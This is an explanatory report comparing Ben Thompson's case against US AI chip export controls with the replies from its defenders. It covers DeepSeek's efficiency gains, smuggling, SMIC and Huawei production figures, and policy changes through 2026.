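# Ben Thompson's case against US AI chip export controls, and the replies

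## The export controls and the people arguing about them

Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to sell China advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These rules are export controls, which forbid or require licenses for the sale of listed goods and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the controls aim to limit the computing power, or compute, that Chinese companies can get to train and run frontier AI models, both military and civilian.

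Ben Thompson is one of the best-known critics of the controls. He has written Stratechery, a newsletter on the business and strategy of technology, since 2013. He has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, which is relevant because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. He argues that barring China from those chips pushes it to build its own, weakens American firms' position and makes Taiwan less safe.

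Defenders of the controls include Gregory Allen and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. Allen moved from the Pentagon's AI office to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which now lists Allen as a former senior adviser. The defenders answer that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, the ability to design and make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, and that the controls keep it short of compute in the meantime. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief from the law-and-economics center ICLE, treats timelines and predictions as central to the dispute. That seems right, because both sides expect China to catch up given enough time, but they disagree about how long that will take and how much the US will gain before then.

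Thompson interviewed Allen about the controls in December 2022, May 2023, October 2023 and December 2024. The interviews are for subscribers, but *SMIC*, an index of Stratechery's coverage of the Chinese chipmaker, summarizes each of the last three in one line. In May 2023 they discussed the decision of Japan and the Netherlands to join the controls, and whether anyone could have avoided this path. In December 2024 they discussed what had gone wrong earlier and why the US needs to accept that it "already declared silicon war".

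### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, AMD is its main American rival, and Huawei designs the Ascend line in China. Most chip designers own no factories. In the 1980s a new chip company needed $50 million to $100 million, mainly for manufacturing, as Thompson recounts in Stratechery's *Chips and Geopolitics*. TSMC, which Morris Chang founded in Taiwan in 1987, removed that cost by operating as a foundry, a company that makes only other firms' designs. This allowed Nvidia to start in 1993 with only $20 million. SMIC is TSMC's counterpart in mainland China.

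AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it.

Foundries and memory makers in turn depend on a small group of toolmakers: Applied Materials and Lam Research in the US, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to draw transistors on a silicon wafer. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers and so can draw much finer lines in one pass. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. According to Thompson's 2022 Stratechery article *Chips and China*, one machine cost about $120 million and had more than 100,000 parts.

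A foundry without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same wafer several times with DUV light. The extra steps raise costs and lower the yield, the share of chips that work. SMIC uses this method to make 7-nanometer-generation chips, including Huawei's Ascend. In early 2025, Thompson expected that SMIC would not advance beyond that generation until a Chinese supplier developed EUV.

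US rules can interrupt each of these steps. BIS can refuse a license for the finished chip, the memory, or the tools. It can also reach foundries abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology or software. TSMC uses American tools, so Washington can forbid it from making chips for Huawei. Another rule requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless there are approved grounds to think otherwise, so that a Chinese firm cannot simply order one through a little-known designer. Thompson uses "chip ban" for the rules that keep Chinese firms from getting advanced AI chips or using the foundries that make them. He views the separate equipment ban, which covers chipmaking machines, very differently.

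### The rules from 2018 to 2025

The first controls targeted single companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from selling to ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, for seven years. According to *The U.S.-China Face-off* (Chandler, 2018), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said ZTE had broken a settlement, reached the year before, over sales to countries under US sanctions. President Trump soon made a deal that spared ZTE. In May 2019 the administration stopped US companies from selling to Huawei without permission, and a year later it barred Huawei from TSMC's foundries as well. TSMC could absorb the loss. Its chairman, Mark Liu, granted that Huawei was a big customer but added "we have 499 customers", according to Fortune's *Semiconductors are a weapon in the U.S.-China trade war* (2020).

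In October 2022 the Biden administration widened its controls from particular companies to all of China. *US restricts GPU sales to China* quotes a New York Times report that suppliers now needed a special license to send advanced computing chips or chipmaking equipment there, and that an official told reporters the government would deny most applications. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just inside the limits. The H800 was a version of the H100, its best AI chip at the time, with lower interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips in a cluster pass data to one another. The A800 was a version of an older chip with the same kind of reduction. The administration tightened the rules in October 2023, primarily to target these two chips, as Thompson explained in Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore’s Law*. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had less computing power as well.

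The December 2024 round covered HBM, widened the foreign direct product rule and put more Chinese firms on the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that US exporters may not supply without a license. China had stockpiled so much beforehand that the rules may already have been partly obsolete, as ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* suggested at the time. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world.

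The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes both steps. In May 2025 the administration also announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. That winter it opened the way for sales of the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory and is far more powerful than the H20.

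### What China may buy in December 2026

Advanced AI chips can't be exported to China without a license, but BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November and that EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

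The records, however, carry the note "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Part of the reason is that Beijing runs its own import licensing. In August it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case, and required most of each company's American allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

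BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the license requirement for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and AMD's equivalent depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is based. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needs a license just as its head office does. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips through such subsidiaries for up to 18 months before the confirmation, although Trump officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed.

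Chinese companies can also rent compute by training models on chips in someone else's data center abroad. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that its purpose is to keep firms from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipment. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center, or a group of linked ones, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about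 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips leak from those countries to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt. The rule gives foundries fewer ways to rebut the presumption about data-center chips, and it formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so details may still change. Morrison Foerster sees a steady expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", though the H200 licenses are the large exception.

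### Thompson's position

The core of Thompson's argument predates the chip ban. In a members' Update dated April 17, 2018 (listed in *ZTE*), Thompson treated the ZTE ban as unrelated to the trade war then under way. In the same coverage, Thompson predicted that hardware would split into separate American and Chinese spheres. China was "already investing heavily in chips", Thompson wrote, and the ban would spur it to take on the high-precision components that it had been content to import. The main reply from defenders of the controls is that China was already making this effort. Both sides agree that it was, and they have disputed ever since how much the bans added to it.

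A year later Thompson sounded more supportive of pressure. In Stratechery's *China, Leverage, and Values*, written after the first Huawei restrictions, he rejected the idea that Washington had started a technological cold war, on the grounds that China had already shut out American internet services for a decade. He thought the US had as much leverage as it ever would. But he also argued that the US, by tolerating a one-sided relationship and continuing to sell, had left China without the motivation to replace American hardware. This is his later argument in reverse, because it implies that selling holds a rival industry back.

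When the administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Thompson added a warning about Taiwan. He argued that a war there would wreck factories that both the US and China need, and that China would have less to lose from a war if it could no longer buy from those factories.

Thompson wrote most fully about the October 2022 controls, in Stratechery. He expected them to have a significant effect on Chinese AI in the medium term, because China would have to recreate TSMC, ASML and ASML's own suppliers, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. In the long run, though, he thought the US may have given up a permanent advantage. Factories are so expensive, and each chip so cheap once a factory exists, that nobody had a commercial reason to challenge TSMC or ASML while it was possible to buy from them. The controls made that impossible for China, which knew that EUV machines could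 be built and had the money to tolerate poor yields. Chinese chipmakers would also now have Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as demanding customers, which could help them improve as TSMC had by working closely with Apple, AMD and Nvidia.

At the end of August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC. Many in Washington took it as proof that the controls had failed. Thompson thought it unremarkable, since SMIC had made a 7-nanometer chip a year earlier and TSMC had once produced that generation in volume with only DUV machines. In January 2025 he wrote in Stratechery that the reaction in Washington had been "overwrought", and he blamed it for the dramatic expansion of the chip ban that followed. But by his own account the October 2023 rules were aimed mainly at Nvidia's reduced-capability chips, so the phone can explain only part of that expansion. Thompson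 was not calling for repeal at the time either. According to its summary, his essay on the October rules offered "the key to succeeding with the China chip ban".

The retrospective comes from Thompson's January 27, 2025 essay on DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that had just matched leading American models using H800s. Thompson wrote of chips that "the U.S. is justified in keeping them away from China". This was part of what Thompson called the easiest argument to make, that America's lead in software was evaporating and that a government can embargo hardware but not know-how. Thompson accepted that an embargo might help in the short term, but objected that it encourages China to compete in chips and chipmaking equipment, which the US dominates.

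A month later, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Thompson proposed ending the chip ban, so that Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and Huawei and others could again have their designs made at TSMC. Ideally, this would be part of a wider bargain with Beijing. At the same time, the US would close the loopholes in the equipment ban so that SMIC and the other Chinese foundries would fall behind and their customers would return to Taiwan. He also proposed subsidizing American factories, both Intel's most advanced lines and those making the older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances.

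Thompson acknowledged that ending the chip ban "does, without question, unleash China in terms of AI". His plan also has a risk that he objects to in the chip ban. He argues that the chip ban pushes China to develop its own chips, but tightening the equipment ban, as he proposes, raises the risk that China will develop its own chipmaking tools. He accepts that risk because the overriding goal of his plan is to make China depend on Taiwan. A reader who cares chiefly about long-term American dominance, and less about Taiwan, has no obvious reason to treat the two bans differently. According to the summary of a follow-up on Stratechery, ending the chip ban "might be a mistake", and those who want more controls should admit that they could be wrong too.

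Thompson repeated the proposal in January 2026, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, and welcomed the decision to sell the H200. US policy has followed only part of the proposal, since the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips and Huawei still cannot use TSMC.

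## Did the chip ban make DeepSeek more efficient?

DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, in December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons through a problem before answering. A week later, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded on the iPhone, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, according to Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Thompson argued in "DeepSeek FAQ," published in Stratechery on January 27, that the chip ban had helped produce the engineering behind V3.

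### Thompson's argument

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Chinese firms could legally buy these until October 2023, so Thompson saw no violation of the export controls. The H800 does AI calculations as fast as the H100, but chips in the same server exchange data more slowly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), explains that Nvidia cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between these chips, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

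The H800's slower links looked like a serious handicap. Large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and according to Thompson everyone assumed that a leading model needed faster links. V3's design also adds to the traffic. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that most of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) are divided among many small networks called experts. Each token, a word or piece of a word, goes through only a few experts and so uses 37 billion parameters. This saves computation, but the experts sit on different chips, so the tokens have to travel between them.

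DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15% of the chip, to manage this traffic. Thompson wrote that this is impossible in CUDA, the Nvidia programming software that most AI developers use. The engineers had to use PTX, a lower-level language that gives finer control but is much harder to write. Thompson called this an "insane level of optimization" that only makes sense on H800s. He reasoned that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and optimized less, because American labs had found it easier to pay Nvidia for better systems. He concluded that earlier versions of the chip ban "seem to have directly led to DeepSeek's innovations", and he expected the same methods to work on Huawei's Ascend chips.

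### The $5.6 million training run

Many people did not believe how little V3 had cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and assumes a rental price of $2:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Most of those hours went into pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The figure covers only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a House subcommittee in 2025, Allen therefore warned against comparing it with the hundreds of millions of dollars American firms are said to need.

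Thompson also gave the figures for checking whether so few hours could be enough. He put the work at 333.3 billion operations per token, and the top speed of all 2,048 chips together at 3.97 exaflops, or 3.97 billion billion operations a second:

333.3 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 4.93 × 10²⁴ operations

4.93 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.97 × 10¹⁸ per second) ≈ 1.24 million seconds, or 345 hours

345 hours × 2,048 chips ≈ 0.7 million GPU-hours

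DeepSeek reported about four times as many hours, so its chips averaged roughly 25% of their top speed. Zhao and colleagues later gave a lower figure of 250 billion operations per token, which reduces the average to about 19%. Both averages are believable because chips never reach their top speed in practice, and DeepSeek did part of the work in more precise number formats, which run slower than Thompson's figure assumes.

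### How much the H800 explains

DeepSeek's papers partly support Thompson. Zhao and colleagues write that in training they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across several chips, because the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth makes it inefficient.

Other choices would have been useful on an H100 too. For example, DeepSeek lets each token visit experts on at most four servers. This reduces traffic on InfiniBand, the network between servers, which is about a quarter as fast as NVLink, the network between H800s within a server. The gap would be larger on an H100, which has faster NVLink. The 20 processing units that impressed Thompson spend much of their time forwarding data between these two networks. DeepSeek also compressed the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory. V3 uses 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model,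 which saves memory on any chip. Thompson's claim that the design makes sense only on H800s is therefore too strong.

There is better evidence that the controls limited how many chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek built a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" it installed just over 2,000. This supports Thompson's guess that DeepSeek would otherwise have used a larger cluster. It also supports the defenders of the controls, who wanted to keep Chinese clusters small.

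### Allen's reply

Allen accepts some of this and credits Thompson by name. In the CSIS report, Allen says DeepSeek's methods fit the H800's slow links, which is strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. Allen also grants that Chinese firms chose efficiencies suited to the H800 because that was their most attractive option.

But Allen denies that the controls created the drive for efficiency. Every leading laboratory was already trying to get more out of its chips, because it could use the computing power it saved to build a more capable model. Allen cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that better algorithms and designs triple efficiency each year, and he sees V3 as continuing that trend. American firms had already found some of DeepSeek's methods and kept them private. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, was obsessed with computing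 efficiency before the US imposed any chip controls.

Allen also thinks the right comparison is with a China that could buy as many chips as it wanted. Elon Musk's xAI was then running a cluster of 200,000 H100s, about a hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Chinese firms had been spending nearly as much on data centers as American ones before the controls, and Allen considers it entirely possible that without them China would already be ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, makes a similar argument in *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). FAI grants that necessity can spur invention, but points out that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would benefit from losing 90% of their computing power. Thompson doesn't dispute this. He wrote in "DeepSeek FAQ" that DeepSeek "would be even more effective with more computing", but he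 objects to the ban's long-term effects.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen also reports Liang as saying that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes this to the H800. This evidence is weaker, because in Heim and Huang's longer quotation in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, Liang reaches the fourfold figure by including a twofold gap in data efficiency, which comes from training methods, not chips.

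Heim and Huang also argue, against Thompson, that finding ways to use fewer chips may itself require many chips, because it takes a lot of trial and error. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then its best AI chip, by mid-2022, before the controls began. If Heim and Huang are right, DeepSeek became efficient partly because it once had plenty of compute.

### Why the H800 was legal

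American officials had not expected the H800 to exist. According to Allen, the October 2022 rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed. Officials thought this would leave China with the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the limits.

They did not realize that Nvidia could alter chips after making them. Its chips contain electrical fuses that let Nvidia switch off a defective part and still sell the rest. Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to slow the chip's links without reducing its processing power. This produced the A800, which it could legally sell to China. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering.

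Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, including some chips that few people use for AI. Heim and Huang therefore date the real controls from that October, and judge that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. This makes V3 a poor test of the controls for either side. DeepSeek's success cannot show that strict controls fail, because the controls were not yet strict, and a restriction that slowed DeepSeek so little is unlikely to have forced most of its inventions.

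Allen concludes that the worst policy is to "regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement", since the US then suffers nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and gets none of the strategic benefits. Thompson also saw big loopholes in the chip ban, but he would rather give up the ban. Allen wants the government to close the loopholes and give BIS more money and staff. When Allen wrote, BIS had fewer than 600 employees to police sensitive exports of every kind.

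### DeepSeek's chip count and smuggling

It is still unclear how many chips DeepSeek had in early 2025, or whether it had obtained all of them legally. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which US rules had never allowed into China. Thompson suspected Wang had misread a post about 50,000 "Hopper" chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800 and H20 as well as the H100.

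*DeepSeek Debates*, from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, whose founder wrote that post, estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share around 50,000 Hoppers. These include about 10,000 H800s, but also about 10,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* reports a much lower estimate of 10,000 old A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, with no illegal purchases. The chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of DeepSeek's Hoppers on the first estimate and about two-thirds on the second, so the estimates imply very different degrees of scarcity.

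Smuggling grew after the US government banned the H800. Until then, Chinese firms could legally buy chips nearly as good as the originals. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources described major H100 operations by early 2024. That year The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which claimed deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines that they could show inspectors.

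On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced AI chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee that the chips were inside smuggled computers, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Nvidia is investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, but has found no proof that it smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't establish how much compute China gains from it.

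In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often do this without breaking any rule.

### Chinese models in 2026

Allen judged that DeepSeek's models of January 2025 were about as good as the best American ones from summer 2024. The gap is similar in late 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, released in April, matches the leading closed models on many measures of reasoning. But the strongest public American models are still some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and American laboratories have better unreleased models.

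FAI had predicted in January 2025 that the American lead in hardware would compound as China's stockpiled chips aged. So far the gap between public models has not obviously widened. One possible reason is that Chinese laboratories have gained access to newer chips. In November 2026 Will DePue published evidence of this in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished model. DePue searched for the type of chip and the starting values that would reproduce those traces. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it.

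V3 matched the Hopper generation, though the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100. Both of DeepSeek's V4 models matched the newer, restricted Blackwell chips. DePue estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, about the same as the number of slower H800s used to train V3. The newest models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell, while those from Alibaba and Tencent still matched Hopper.

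This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, but it does not show that DeepSeek broke the law. DePue could not establish where the chips were or how DeepSeek got to use them, and DeepSeek may have rented them abroad. The method identifies the kind of chip that generated the starting values, which was probably also the kind used for training. The V4 paper is subtitled "Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence", so if DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwell, it kept working on efficiency even with much better chips. That would support Allen's view that laboratories pursue efficiency whatever chips they have.

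Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may also explain some of the catch-up. Thompson thought it would be odd if DeepSeek had not done this with American models. Allen considers the evidence quite strong, because DeepSeek's early models often replied "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. Neither estimates how much distillation contributed. It does not reduce the computing needed for each token, so it cannot explain V3's low cost per token. But it can give a model better text to learn from, so the model needs less training to reach a given standard. Some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency may therefore come from American laboratories' spending rather than from the chip ban.

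DeepSeek is also preparing to use Chinese chips. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team reported using 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model, refining it after its main training (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Chinese chips run finished models well but still struggle with training (Feng 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). But Liang has told investors that training on domestic chips is a major priority, and expected Huawei's training chips in the fourth quarter of the year at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

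On September 30, DeepSeek released versions of its software tools for Ascend. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. Thompson's prediction that DeepSeek's work would carry over to Ascend is starting to come true. Shan and Patel attribute the shift partly to DeepSeek being unable to buy enough compute, which fits Thompson's argument, and partly to pressure to build an entirely Chinese system, which might have existed without the ban.

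## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Thompson's long-term objection to the chip ban is that it helps Chinese chipmakers improve. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia or TSMC has to turn to Huawei and SMIC, even though their chips are worse. Its orders give them money and practice, and its engineers write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes developers less dependent on Nvidia's CUDA. In time, he argues, the Chinese suppliers become good enough to win customers abroad.

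Thompson expected Huawei's Ascend chips to become competitive first in inference (running a finished model). In February 2025 he argued in Stratechery that inference depends more on memory bandwidth than on processor speed, and that Chinese firms could improve bandwidth without more advanced factories. They could also make up for inefficient chips by building more data centers and supplying more power, which China does much better than the US. If Huawei could return to TSMC, Thompson expected it to order less from SMIC and feel less urgency, though not to drop SMIC entirely. His claim is about the speed of China's effort, so the reply that China would have made the effort anyway doesn't answer it.

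The same reasoning counts against the tighter equipment ban that Thompson wants, because a foundry that cannot buy American tools has to fund a Chinese toolmaker. Thompson accepts that risk for Taiwan's sake, although Western toolmakers could face long-term competition and have less money for research. The plan would be easier to defend if tools were much harder to copy than chips, and Allen provides some evidence that they are.

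### China's plans before the controls

Allen set out the defenders' reply most fully in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. In 2015 China published targets for making its own chips, and the Communist Party's Central Office later ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. Huawei was ready to benefit, having launched a 7-nanometer AI chip, the first Ascend 910, in mid-2019, the year before Nvidia sold one of that generation. TSMC made the chip, and Huawei could not meet demand once the US cut it off from TSMC in 2020. In this case the controls set back a Chinese rival that had grown while it could use the best foreign factories.

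Allen also points to industries the US did not target with export controls. The US never restricted exports of the equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018, and its Shanghai factory now gets more than 95% of its parts locally. Those suppliers also serve Tesla's competitors.

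These examples show that foreign sales and investment do not stop China from building a rival industry. But they bear more on the equipment ban than on the chip ban. Tesla trained Chinese workers and suppliers, whereas a finished Nvidia chip from Taiwan gives a Chinese foundry no practice in making one. The closer parallel is the help Western toolmakers gave Chinese chipmakers before October 2022, which Allen's industry sources say sometimes included research on advanced manufacturing processes. Thompson, too, wants to keep that kind of help from China's advanced foundries.

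For finished products, Allen uses the example of nuclear submarines. If the US sold China its best ones, Allen argues, China would buy them, copy what it could and keep funding its own shipyards. Allen concludes that no American policy would persuade China to stop pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. That is probably right about the government, but most buyers of AI chips are companies that want the best product, unlike a navy, which buys what its government tells it to.

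Chinese companies had resisted buying Chinese chips for decades, despite government pressure, because foreign ones were generally better. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, argues that the controls gave companies their own reason to buy at home, since Washington might cut off their foreign supply. It concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" the drive for self-reliance. This view differs from Allen's and is the best support for Thompson's mechanism.

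Their strongest figures are for chipmaking equipment. Chinese firms supplied about 10% to 15% of China's equipment before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Allen had cited a September 2024 forecast by Bernstein Research that China might miss its 30% target for equipment. He took Bernstein's analysis to show that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than export controls do. But the 2025 share exceeded the target, in an industry where the controls are strict. This weakens Allen's argument and suggests that Thompson's plan would strengthen Chinese equipment makers.

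The controls may not have caused the whole increase, because China has also put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry under programs that began in 2014 and 2015. CSIS thinks the gains probably reflect tools for older kinds of chip, which are easier to make. Chinese-made chips still met only about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, against a target of 70%.

Allen accepts part of this argument. He told the senators that the 2018 ban on ZTE made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders. The memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, with more than 800 people working on the effort full time. Allen argues that the controls increased China's desire to make its own tools, which is different from the ability to make them. YMTC's example is also a problem for Thompson, because the company acted out of fear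 of future controls. Repealing the chip ban would not remove that fear, since a later president could restore the ban.

### How much SMIC and Huawei can make

The equipment ban limits how much orders from Chinese customers can help China's chipmakers improve their chips. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in April 2018 but never received it. Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might have roughly caught up with the world leaders if they could have bought such tools.

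Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS gives the best picture of SMIC at that time, based largely on anonymous industry and government sources. SMIC could process about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometer line. Each wafer held about 80 Ascend dies, the bare processors before packaging. About 20% of them worked fully, compared with a yield of about 41.5% at TSMC when Nvidia moved to the same generation in 2020.

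SMIC had enough lithography machines but was short of American tools for etching wafers, depositing material on them and inspecting the results. The shortage limited both output and yield. Low output then lowered yield further, because engineers learn by studying the chips a production line makes. So more orders could not give SMIC much more practice until it had more tools.

Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, and about 75% of the finished chips survived packaging. Each wafer therefore produced about six:

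80 dies × 20% = 16 working dies

16 ÷ 2 × 75% = 6 finished chips

So SMIC could have made at most 120,000 of these chips a month, and fewer in practice because it also made Huawei's phone processors. It aimed to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which would raise the maximum to 300,000 chips. It could plan this expansion because it had acquired American tools from Huawei's factory and from two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun. Those two had told their suppliers they would make only older kinds of chip.

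Besides relying on SMIC, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the controls. After packaging losses, that was enough for about 750,000 chips. Huawei also had at least a year's supply of HBM, mostly from Samsung. The American plan to restrict HBM had leaked in August 2024, four months before the rule took effect. Much of Huawei's apparent progress in early 2025 therefore came from foreign factories and weak enforcement, and is poor evidence of whether the ban had improved Chinese manufacturing. Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in inference, and DeepSeek found it unattractive for training.

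The figures for 2026 are mainly forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make about 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the fourth quarter as in the first. TrendForce, a market research firm, projected that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Huawei also faces more domestic competition. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, which it compares to the H20, and at least nine Chinese designers have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips.

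These numbers show rapid growth, but Chinese chipmakers can hold a large share of their home market and still supply few chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a speaker expects no Chinese chip to match the H100 until the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia released it. Nvidia's 2027 chip should by then be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. CSIS describes reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine with parts from old ASML machines, but SMIC would need a steady supply of such machines and spare parts to make advanced chips in volume.

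### Would American chips replace Chinese ones?

If Thompson is right, selling Nvidia's chips to China should take business from Huawei. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) argues that for now it would not. It estimated Chinese AI chip output from China's capacity to make processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That output would equal 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026, counting the chips TSMC makes for American designers as American. Since China wants far more chips than it can make, Huawei can sell everything it produces whether or not Nvidia is in the market. American sales would add to China's supply without replacing any of it.

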